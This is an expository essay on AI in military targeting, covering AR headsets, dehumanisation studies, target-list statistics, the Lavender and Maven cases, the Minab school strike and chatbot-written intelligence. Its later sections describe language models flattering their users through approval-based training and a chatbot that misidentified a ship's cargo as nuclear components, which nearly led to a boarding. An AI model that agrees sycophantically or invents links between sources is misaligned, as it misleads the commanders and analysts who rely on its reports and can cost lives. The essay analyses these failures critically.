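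The Army bought 10,000 headsets of the first two versions of IVAS, which reportedly gave users headaches, eyestrain and nausea, according to the Congressional Research Service. A report by the government's auditors, quoted in Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*, cites the Army's own finding that the headsets "did not perform better than existing equipment". Nearly all of them will stay in storage. The testing office says the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version. Soldiers did use prototypes of a third version on one real mission, working with Border Patrol agents on the Mexican border in mid-2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage*.

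The replacement programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is still at the prototype stage. Anduril has a contract worth $159 million, and the start-up Rivet has one worth $195 million. Soldier Systems Daily's *Elbit America Awarded U.S. Army Contract* (2026) reports that a third company, Elbit America, announced a $120.5 million award in March. Rivet says it has delivered 70 pairs of smart glasses. Its chief executive describes having soldiers command AI agents through the glasses as a longer-term goal, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026).

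DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anduril's version, though most of it comes from the company. Army Rangers tried the glasses in early August 2026, but the devices still belonged to Anduril and had not been formally delivered. Quay Barnett, who runs this part of the business, said the design was not "the right solution for nighttime use". The government has approved a different design, in which cameras feed a digital screen close to the eye so that the daytime overlays also work in the dark. Anduril expects to deliver 170 of these prototypes, with testing to begin around the end of January 2027. A decision on production could come in fiscal year 2028.

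EagleEye is a combined helmet and display that Anduril is funding itself, without a request from the military, according to РБК-Україна's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, a Ukrainian news report relaying MIT Technology Review. Computer vision is meant to recognise threats such as enemy trucks and artillery. Former soldiers and analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that a soldier can cope with radio messages, graphics and his surroundings at once. Road to VR's *Anduril Shows a Glimpse of EagleEye’s Wide Field-of-view Night Vision Imaging* reports the founder's claim of an 84-degree field of view. Soldier Systems Daily, a trade blog, complained that Anduril offered few technical specifications and relied on static displays and "a few AI created videos".

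| Function | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Night-vision goggles with thermal imaging | The Army had bought 35,000 of one model by September 2025 |
| Navigation and aiming through the headset | Built into IVAS, now in storage; prototypes from its successors |
| Night view that passes entirely through cameras and a screen | Approved for Anduril's next prototypes |
| Automatic marking of threats in the wearer's view | Advertised for EagleEye |
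| Command of AI agents through the glasses | A company goal |
| Changing how people look | In none of these descriptions |

The figure for the goggles comes from their maker, L3Harris (2025), which has also connected them to Anduril's software. That connection could add functions to goggles the Army already owns, but the purchase does not mean that 35,000 soldiers see AI labels. Anduril says it has tried Lattice on IVAS headsets in four soldier exercises, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril secures $159 million contract*, but this does not show how often the labels were right. Automatic labelling is much further along on ordinary screens, as Ukraine's use of it on drone video shows.

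### Seeing people as objects or as animals

Even an accurate label could make killing easier if it makes the person it marks seem less human. In *Dehumanizing the Enemy*, French and Jack (2015) use psychology, neuroscience and military ethics to explain how this happens. They begin with evidence that ordinary people will harm others even when they are in no danger themselves. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, about two-thirds of participants obeyed a supposed scientist who told them to give someone in another room increasingly strong electric shocks, which they did not know were fake. Participants were more likely to refuse if another participant rebelled or a second authority contradicted the first.

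French and Jack cite Christopher Browning's history of a German police battalion that murdered Jews in Poland. The men could ask to be excused from the shooting, and some did. Browning argues that pressure from superiors and comrades would probably not have been enough to make men kill without years of propaganda that dehumanised the victims.

Dehumanisation takes two forms, which psychologists associate with different emotions. People who see others as objects or machines feel indifferent to them, and military phrases such as "neutralizing targets" encourage this view. People who see others as animals or monsters feel disgust. French and Jack connect the difference to two networks of brain regions, one for analytic thinking and one for understanding another person's experience, which tend to suppress each other. Thinking of someone as an object barely uses either network. Thinking of someone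 as an animal uses both, because the enemy's plans still matter even though his feelings do not. French and Jack consider this state unstable and associate it with rage, revenge and war crimes.

They conclude that armies should train soldiers to see enemies as objects, but only during combat, and should put equal effort into "re-humanization". They compare the soldier to a surgeon, who usually operates with the patient's face covered but talks to the patient before and afterwards. They also say the coldness must be tied to a task and a specific threat, never to a whole people. They don't think the coldness can last, since even drone pilots, whose screens resemble a video game, have reportedly developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Microsoft employees who protested against the headset contract in 2019 also compared the headset to a video game, but they feared it would make killing feel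 unreal.

A numbered box around a man probably belongs with the first form of dehumanisation, and a filter that turned him into a monster would belong with the second. But the comparison with surgery has a weakness when applied to overlays. Staff cover the patient's face after the diagnosis and consent, whereas an overlay puts a box around a man while the soldier is still deciding whether he may attack the man, which is when he most needs to notice that the man is frightened or confused. French and Jack defend coldness only towards an enemy whom the soldier has already identified.

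The brain evidence also comes from outside combat. In the chapter's own study, which was still under review when the chapter appeared, ordinary people viewed short stories about others, such as a thirsty runner who kneels to drink from a puddle. The results suggest that small differences in how a person is depicted change how others think about that person. The study did not test labels, soldiers or decisions to shoot.

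### The face-blurring experiments

*Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changing a person's appearance changes how others treat them. The preprint's participants were members of the public recruited online. In the Dictator Game, a participant divided $2 between themselves and a partner who had no say. In the Charity Game, the participant divided $2 between the partner and the World Food Programme, and could keep nothing. A filter replaced some partners' faces with a coarse grid of single-colour squares. One round of each game counted for real money.

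| Study | Participants | What they saw | Dictator Game, when the partner was blurred | Charity Game, when the partner was blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 recruited, 200 finished | Still pictures, either all blurred or all clear | 14 cents less for the partner | No clear difference |
| 2 | 211 | Still pictures, some blurred and some clear | 29 cents less for the partner | 20 cents more for the charity |
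| 3 | 200 | Live video, some blurred and some clear | 17 cents less for the partner | 23 cents less for the charity |

Participants in the first two studies played ten rounds of each game. In the third they played five, each after a 30-second video call in which software blurred only the partner's moving face. The standard errors in the Dictator Game were 5, 2 and 3 cents, so any of the three results is unlikely to be due to chance. Combining the studies, Köbis and colleagues estimate that blurring increased selfishness by about 15%.

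Results from the Charity Game were inconsistent. The researchers had thought that blurring a partner's face might help people decide impartially, as when an employer removes photographs from job applications. Blurring appeared to do so in the second study, but the effect reversed in the third. They suggest that the video call made people more generous towards a partner they had just met, but admit that they have "no convincing explanation" for the inconsistency.

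The result in the Dictator Game seems solid, though its size is less certain. The largest effect comes from the second study, where each participant saw both blurred and clear pictures and could have guessed what the experiment was about. In an interview about the project, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *New Technologies Have the Potential to Permanently Change the Fabric of Society*, Lorenz-Spreen says that blurring has a stronger effect in video than in photographs. The effect in video is larger only than the one in the first study, and the difference is just 3 cents. He also says the calls had no sound. The institute's *AI-Mediated Communication* concludes that "bad use seems more likely than good use". But the experimenters decided which faces to blur, so the studies do not show what people would do if they controlled such a filter.

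Shooting someone is very different from keeping 17 cents. The participants had no orders, no training and nothing to fear, and their partners were harmless strangers, whereas a soldier may believe the man in front of him is about to fire. Keeping the money also benefited the participant, while an unnecessary killing usually brings a soldier no benefit. Fear could make a filter's effect much larger, or it could affect the soldier so strongly that the filter made no difference. Köbis and colleagues say they did not test how people treat members of an opposing group.

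At 300 metres a soldier can't make out a face even without a filter, so blurring it makes no difference. The experiments are more relevant to a checkpoint, a house search or a drone camera at full zoom. Even there, they support only the modest conclusion that hiding a person's face can make others somewhat less considerate of that person when being inconsiderate has no consequences for them.

### "Men Against Fire"

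In "Men Against Fire", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, soldiers hunt people who look to them like monstrous mutants. An AI filter in the soldiers' vision changes how these people look, to overcome the soldiers' reluctance to kill. The thought experiment is useful because it doesn't require the soldiers to be cruel or careless. They reason correctly from what they see and kill people they would otherwise have spared. The filter manipulates them by almost any definition, whether or not their prior consent could make it acceptable.

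There is no known public evidence that any army has fielded a system that disguises people. The published descriptions of IVAS, its successor and EagleEye include no such function. A secret function would not appear in them, which is a reason to inspect the systems but not evidence that such a function exists.

Software can already alter moving faces in live video, as Köbis and colleagues did with the help of free face-detection software. See-through glasses would limit such a filter because they add light to a scene, so they can cover a person with a bright shape but cannot easily make him disappear. Anduril's planned night display would remove that limit because the wearer would see everything as an image on a screen, which software could in principle change. The design's ordinary purpose is to help soldiers see in the dark.

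The episode takes its title from a book by the American officer S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed after the Second World War that only 15–20% of soldiers tried to shoot to kill. If he was right, armies have a strong motive to make killing easier. French and Jack acknowledge that others have challenged his method, but think there is still significant support for his general conclusion. One work they cite on the dispute is K. C. Jordan's *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They also repeat a report by the writer Dave Grossman that 90% of the muskets recovered from American Civil War battlefields were still loaded, about half of them several times over.

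Neither claim is good evidence that most soldiers have moral objections to killing. A soldier may hold his fire because he can't see a target or is terrified, and one who loads a musket repeatedly without firing may have panicked. Without a reliable count of who fired and some way to find out why the others did not, researchers can't use Marshall's percentage to estimate how much reluctance a filter would have to overcome.

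The US Army nevertheless believed him enough to change its training. Grossman describes how instructors drilled soldiers to fire at human-shaped targets and avoided the word "kill". David Livingstone Smith, whom French and Jack also quote, writes that firing rates rose in Korea and were far higher by Vietnam, but that psychological disorders also increased. If the training worked as he says, armies can weaken soldiers' reluctance to kill with practice targets and a change of vocabulary. A filter would differ mainly in that the soldier could not see past it, whereas a recruit who has learned to say "target" can still see when the target is a child.

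### What a display must show

Under the law of armed conflict, a soldier may use an overlay to choose targets only if it lets him apply the rules on whom he may attack. In the Lieber Institute's analysis, the law professors Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu say that a display must give enough detail to establish the status of the people it shows. An image that shows only a group of people may not be enough, unless the soldier knows that everyone in the area is an enemy fighter. Otherwise he needs further signs, such as uniforms, emblems or weapons. Thermal outlines seen through smoke could easily lack the necessary detail even though they are accurate.

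The requirement is harder to meet when civilians may be taking part in the fighting, because they lose their protection only while they do so. A civilian talking on a phone is not a lawful target for that alone, but may be one if the call gives soldiers' position to the enemy, and camera images can't show which kind of call it is. Lawless and Nasu think AI could eventually help by analysing gait, gestures and the way people handle objects, if the results are reasonably reliable. But in Airwars' story, software of this kind produced only the label "military-aged males", which is not a legal category.

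Soldiers also cannot judge proportionality from a display that hides everyone the software has not classified as armed. A filter like the one on television would be even worse, because it would remove the uniforms and empty hands that help soldiers tell whom they may attack.

Lawless and Nasu do not think the law prohibits augmented reality in itself. A headset that lets a soldier check a target against other sources can itself count as a precaution. They also say a soldier may ordinarily rely on the device's data, because commanders are responsible for ensuring it works. That division of responsibility is reasonable for a rifle sight, since a competent soldier would probably notice its faults. It is more worrying for a classifier, because the soldier has never seen its library or threshold, so someone above him has to have examined both.

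### If an enemy alters the picture

Lawless and Nasu warn commanders to expect enemies to spoof the sensors by feeding them false signals. A decoy can make the camera produce a false detection, and a false satellite-navigation signal could shift every label sideways. Neither requires breaking into the system. The Congressional Research Service says that an adversary who does break in could access the databases that a headset uses to classify images, or distort the map that units share. The system might then misidentify people and vehicles, and soldiers could kill civilians or each other. An intruder could also take over the small drones that some of these headsets may control.

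A network makes this worse because it spreads errors as efficiently as warnings. Soldiers may disagree with a companion who mistakes a farmer for a gunman, but if someone has changed the shared library, they will all see the same red box around the farmer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A squad therefore needs at least one source of information outside the network, such as a soldier with binoculars.

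Barnett describes a "kill mode" in Anduril's current glasses that clears the graphics and leaves the wearer's natural view, so a soldier who doubts a label can remove it and look at the person directly. The planned night display would offer a weaker check because clearing the graphics would still leave a camera image. If someone had tampered with that image, the soldier would have to lift the display and rely on his own eyes in the dark.

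## Target lists and the confidence figures shown with them

An analyst who approves names from a target list usually cannot check them by looking at the people themselves, as a soldier can when he takes off his headset to check a label. The man on the list may be in another city, and the analyst knows him only from a score, a photograph and a few lines of text. To find out whether the score is misleading, she would need other records about him, and she may have to get those from the same software.

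### How records become a list

A system that recommends people as targets starts by collecting records such as phone calls, locations and social media contacts, and matching them to individuals. Its developers supply examples of people the army already considers fighters. The software looks for features these people share and most others lack, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the examples. Somebody chooses a threshold, and the software removes everyone who scores below it, sorts the remaining names, and shows them to an analyst with a short summary of the evidence.

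Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a talk that the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave about such a tool in February 2023. He said it was "for finding new terrorists". It used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers have one group of people whom the army has linked to armed groups and a far larger group whom nobody has labelled. The method does not need a group of confirmed civilians, which makes it practical but also makes mistakes hard to count. Developers can check how many known members the software finds, but they can only estimate how many civilians it flags, because an unlabelled man with a high score could be an undiscovered fighter or a civilian.

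Human Rights Watch believes the tool is Lavender, or something built on the same technology, and says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That criticism is too harsh on the technique, which can work well if the known members are typical of the others. The army has reason to doubt that they are typical, since the members it knows about are probably the ones who were easiest to find.

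An earlier Israeli system had a similar gap in its data. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes an American security institute's report on the 2021 war in Gaza. The system had plenty of examples of targets but none of the things that analysts had considered and rejected, because the military had not kept them. The software needs those rejected cases to learn what to ignore, such as a water tank that an analyst at first mistook for a launcher. Blaise Misztal, whose group wrote the report, said in 2023 that he hoped the Israelis had since fixed this.

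### Two lists that look the same on the screen

Suppose an army screens 100,000 people in a district, of whom 2,000 are fighters. Its classifier flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. Because 98,000 people are not fighters, the list contains 980 of them along with 1,800 fighters. Headquarters complains that 200 fighters are missing, so somebody loosens the threshold, and the classifier now flags 95% of the fighters and 3% of the others.

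| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged, out of 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Others flagged, out of 98,000 | 980 | 2,940 |
| Names on the list | 2,780 | 4,840 |
| Share of names that are right | 65% | 39% |
| Share of all 100,000 people classified correctly | 98.8% | 97.0% |

The loose list adds 100 fighters and 1,960 people who are not fighters, so only about one in twenty of the added people is a fighter. But the analyst doesn't see the added names as a group. Unless the screen shows the threshold and what it implies, each entry may look just like those on the stricter list, with a name, a photograph and the word "match".

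The last row shows that a high accuracy figure can mean little. A supplier could truthfully call the software 97% accurate at the loose threshold, because it correctly ignores about 95,000 people, but software that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a person picked at random in the district is a fighter are 2,000 to 98,000, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of the rate at which the classifier flags fighters to the rate at which it flags others. At the strict threshold that ratio is 90 ÷ 1 = 90, giving odds of 90 to 49, or 65%. At the loose threshold it is 95 ÷ 3, or about 32, giving odds of 32 to 49, or 39%. A flag at the loose threshold is roughly a third as strong as evidence, even though the classifier finds more fighters.

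The proportion of fighters in the population matters just as much. If the army moves the strict classifier to a district with only 500 fighters among 100,000 people, without changing the software or the threshold, the classifier will flag 450 fighters and 995 others, and only 31% of the names will be right.

A confidence figure beside each name may not help an analyst who can't tell what it means. A score of 0.9 may be calibrated, meaning that 90% of people with that score are fighters, or it may mean only that the person resembles the examples more than most people do. Even a calibrated score becomes wrong if civilians start to behave differently. According to Human Rights Watch, a book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, suggests that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise a person's suspicion score. Once bombing begins, families flee and borrow phones. If that raised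 the share of civilians flagged from 1% to 3%, the number of wrong names in the first district would triple, even with the same threshold.

### Order, defaults and time

Nobody can read 4,840 files at once, so their order matters. If the software ranks people by how likely they are to be fighters, the top of the list should be more reliable than the bottom. If it ranks them by military importance, someone who might be a commander can appear above someone who is certainly a foot soldier. Either way, someone will be at the top even when none of the candidates is a good target. Summers warns in War on the Rocks of a "triage trap", in which the software's sorting determines which options a commander sees. A commander who picks the best of ten proposed strikes has made a real choice, but the list may not have included the option of waiting a day.

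The default is what happens to names that nobody examines. Suppose analysts review a random half of the strict list, leaving about 900 fighters and 490 other people unexamined. If unexamined names stay on the target list, the army may attack the 490 other people, and if they are removed, it loses 900 correct nominations. Choosing the default therefore means deciding who should bear the consequences of mistakes, and an analyst who sees only a "reject" button may never realise that somebody made that choice.

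A summary can make one piece of evidence look like several. An analyst may read that a man belongs to a suspect's chat group and has changed his phone number twice, and think these facts confirm his high score, when the score was calculated from them. The summary may also leave out facts that nobody designed the software to look for, for example that he drives an ambulance or that the record of his address is ten years old.

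A faster pace makes each of these problems worse. At three minutes a name, the strict list takes 139 hours to review. If the analysts have the same time for the loose list, they can spend only 1 minute and 43 seconds on each name, so each name on the worse list gets less scrutiny.

Summers calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the rate widely cited for the war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This is the average interval between strikes, and it would equal the review time only if one person reviewed every target in turn on the same day. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each target, and planners may have approved some targets weeks earlier. Judging how rushed the reviews were would require knowing how long reviewers had particular files open.

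### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known figures on review times come from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that in the war's first weeks the army relied almost completely on the Lavender system, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army did this despite knowing that, by its own standards, the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

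If a tenth of the 37,000 were errors, 3,700 people were wrongly listed. But the 10% figure depends on what the army counted as an error, and nobody outside the army can check how it was calculated. Abraham reports that the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none. An error rate of 10% would also be far lower than on the two invented lists, where 35% and 61% of the names are wrong. The 20-second check that a target is male can catch a mistake only when the target is a woman, so if nearly everyone on the list is a man, nearly every mistake will pass.

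The Israeli military rejected the account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied that the database is a list of operatives whom the army may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

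The denial that any system makes predictions is hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk in which an officer of Unit 8200 described a tool that rates people by their suspected links to militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. A directive to examine each target is also not evidence that officers followed it in October 2023.

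People familiar with the systems later told The Washington Post that vetting a recommendation could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours, which conflicts with initial reports of decisions within seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the newspaper's investigation in a footnote and conclude that those initial reports were "likely incorrect". In their reading, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that its commanders had accepted.

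The investigation supports more of Abraham's account than the footnote suggests, though the 20 seconds should no longer be cited as normal practice. Before the war, the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and at the outset it cut this to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was a man. This person thought it acceptable in a war to halve the intelligence work, but said that "sometimes they cut all the work". The accounts may differ because they describe different units in different weeks.

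The invented example shows roughly how much such a rule reduces errors. Suppose analysts are ten times as likely to find a corroborating piece of intelligence about a fighter as about anyone else. On the loose list, where 39% of the names are right, one such piece raises the chance that a name is right to 87%, and a second, independent piece raises it to 98%. Requiring one piece instead of two therefore increases the share of wrong names from under 2% to about 13%. A piece that comes from the same phone records as the score adds almost no new evidence.

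Senior commanders could not correct for any of this because the reports they received did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former senior official was not sure that the people preparing the reports knew which it was. An individual analyst, however, could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it.

The clearest example of a misleading display in the investigation is a green light that marked buildings as mostly empty. One soldier's unit estimated civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the number of people thought to live there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the system showed a green light, and the analysts could pass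 the target to a commander. For a building that normally houses forty people, a green light therefore allows up to ten people inside. The count also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat, in a territory where, as Human Rights Watch points out, Israel had cut the power lines. If only half of the people still there had a working phone, a count of ten would mean that twenty people were inside.

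Most people would take a green light to mean that a building is empty or nearly empty, and it would mislead a busy commander whatever the designers intended. Nobody has reported whether they chose the colour to speed up approvals or just copied a familiar convention, so there isn't enough evidence to call it manipulation.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines estimates from many such programs and recommends sites to attack, including tunnels, rockets and buildings. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine generated 100 a day. In November 2023 the military said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Some specialists doubt that it is this capable. According to a RUSI commentary, even the Israeli military is unlikely to have an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as the reports describe. RUSI's *The Israel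 Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried checks described in these reports to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and "old-fashioned analyst fatigue", none of which requires sophisticated software.

The best argument against blaming the software is that the people who approved the strikes may have known how many civilians they were likely to kill. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation of the bombing, intelligence sources say the army's files on potential targets include the number of civilians an attack is likely to kill. "Everything is intentional," one of them says. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that has collected soldiers' testimonies, says the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. A former legal adviser to the military put the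 ratio in 2014 at one civilian for a high-level terrorist. The military says its assessments follow the law and its tools have, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

If the sources are right, much of the killing followed from a policy that commanders understood, and a better display would not have prevented it. But the policy's effects also depend on the software. An army that accepts 15 civilian deaths for each low-ranking fighter will kill far more people with 100 new targets a day than with one a week. And a commander who thinks he knows exactly how many people are in a house may be relying on a count of phones.

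### Maven in the war with Iran

American claims for the Maven Smart System are mostly about staffing and speed. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026, units such as the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to cut the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Twenty people achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes instead of hours or days.

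The comparison with 2003 does not include a rate of wrong targets. It also presents the reduction of 1,980 people purely as a saving, though some of the staff in 2003 must have spent part of their time noticing mistakes.

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. It also reports that Claude, Maven's language model, drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, the draft makes approval a kind of default, because a lawyer reviewing it has to find a reason to object, instead of having to find a reason to agree from the evidence alone.

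The same article puts Maven's rate of correct object identification at roughly 60%, based on Defense Department data. The share of its targets that are correct is a separate measure, because analysts may discard many of the mistakes, and a naval base can be on a target list for years without a camera having to recognise it. But 60% is low enough that somebody has to find and discard the mistakes.

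Admiral Cooper, the American commander, says the tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said in a statement quoted by Arab News. There is no reason to doubt that a person approved each strike, but a person also formally approved each strike in Gaza. It would help to know how many proposed targets the reviewers refused. If they refused none of the first 1,000, either the list was extraordinarily good or the review was a weak check.

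### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under twelve. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

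The Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that used to belong to the compound. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, and that the school later had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings. It also had a website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

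The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders know of its findings only through officials who spoke anonymously. They told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from small decisions that added up. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and the military had cut the staff of its civilian-protection units, which never reviewed the site.

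The officials also blame overreliance on AI. The most specific charge, in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, is that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack became public, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

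Palantir and the officials can both be right, because software can work exactly as specified while its users believe it does more. If the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, which could have happened even if Maven displayed nothing false about the school. Showing the age of the information beside the label, for example "military site, last confirmed ten years ago", could have made the error less likely.

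Other people reject the emphasis on AI. Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had maintained the stale data fed into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, thinks it was almost certainly aimed at coordinates that somebody had supplied. The outdated record explains why the school was on a list but not why nobody removed it, and the claim about overreliance is about the failure to remove it.

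It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites a former senior defence official who warned against assuming that it did, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. EconoTimes, however, says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school. Both accounts could be true, because software that draws on an old list will recommend what is on it. Even if Maven did recommend the school, that would not show that an algorithm had misjudged the building, since it may have passed on a human error. The New Indian Express reviewed the reporting in September and found nothing to establish that an AI system independently decided on the attack.

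In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human made the final decision, which is probably true. But the published accounts do not establish what priority or confidence figure, if any, Maven showed for the site, or whether the person who approved the strike looked at a recent image, which would have shown the playground. Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for several months.

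## Language models that write intelligence and argue for a course of action

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can write out the reasons that a target list leaves the analyst to work out. They can also summarise intelligence and draft the recommendation that a commander reads. A good summary saves hours of reading, but when a summary is wrong, the reader also gets an argument for the mistake.

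American forces use these models for more than targeting. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. A Pentagon team in Hawaii built more than 20 AI agents to help sailors with reports and briefings, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Create a WAR’*, whose title refers to a weekly action report. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon also approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Most of these uses are probably harmless, but if only one prompt in 100,000 led to a false statement in a formal report, 20 million prompts would produce 200 such reports.

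### What a written answer adds

American procedure expects a written explanation with each target nomination. Writing one used to take some effort, so an explanation was a sign that somebody had thought about the case. A language model can write one in seconds for any target, including one that nobody should attack. The reader gets an argument she can examine, which is better than Christo's bare seven out of ten. But even when the argument is well organised, she can no longer assume that it convinced a colleague.

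Officers also learn to trust the standard layout of a report because they associate it with trained people and a review process, but a model can copy the layout without either.

A chatbot's answer also depends on the question, whereas a target list looks the same to everyone who opens it. An analyst who asks what a lorry is carrying may get several possibilities. If she asks which items in its load could belong to a missile, she will probably get a list of missile parts. That list may be accurate but leave out the tractor parts in the same load, and a colleague who reads only the answer won't know that she asked only about missiles.

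### How the answer can mislead

Language models write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the text so far. A plausible false statement can read as smoothly as a true one, so the tone of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. Engineers reduce these errors by having the software search a database first and base its answer on the documents it finds. This works better for facts that appear in a single document than for conclusions that combine several. Suppose a ship's manifest lists pressure gauges, which dairies and uranium-enrichment plants both use, and the transcript of an intercepted call mentions a buyer with links to a weapons programme. Both documents are accurate, but if the model writes "gauges for a weapons programme", it has invented the connection. An analyst who checks only that the documents exist will miss the error.

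Summaries can also obscure where a claim came from. A model may write "several sources indicate" when two of three documents merely repeat the third. Once somebody files that summary as a report, it sits in the database next to reports that people wrote, and another analyst's search may return it as confirmation of the same claim. Links to the original documents can prevent some of this, provided each rewrite keeps them.

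Other systems propose what to do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes software that gathers and displays information from software that suggests courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. Thunderforge, an American project, does the second. Its sponsors want it to draft operations plans and orders and to test alternatives in automated wargames. Summers's "triage trap" applies here because the commander sees only the options on the list. A language model also writes the case for each option. If it offers "strike tonight, with some risk to the families nearby" and "wait until morning, with some risk that the launcher escapes", the commander has a real choice. If it offers "strike tonight" and "let the launcher escape", it makes waiting look negligent by omitting the risk to the families and treating the escape as certain.

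Chatbots also tend to agree with the person using them, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. An analyst who suspects that a cargo is nuclear might ask, "Does this manifest confirm it?", which reveals the answer she expects, and the model may say yes. A colleague with the opposite hunch might ask whether the same cargo is harmless and also get a yes. Both would then believe that the software had independently confirmed their view. Human subordinates also tell their superiors what they want to hear, but an experienced commander often knows which of his officers do it.

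Training that rewards approval is part of the explanation. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second program to predict those preferences, and adjust the model until its answers score well with that program. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree, whether or not they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become overly flattering and agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. That was a consumer product, but a military tool retrained on analysts' approval would run the same risk.

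### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. Other outlets relayed the details.

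The fullest account in English is Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

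Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board the ship. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, military aircraft were already in the air and armed teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

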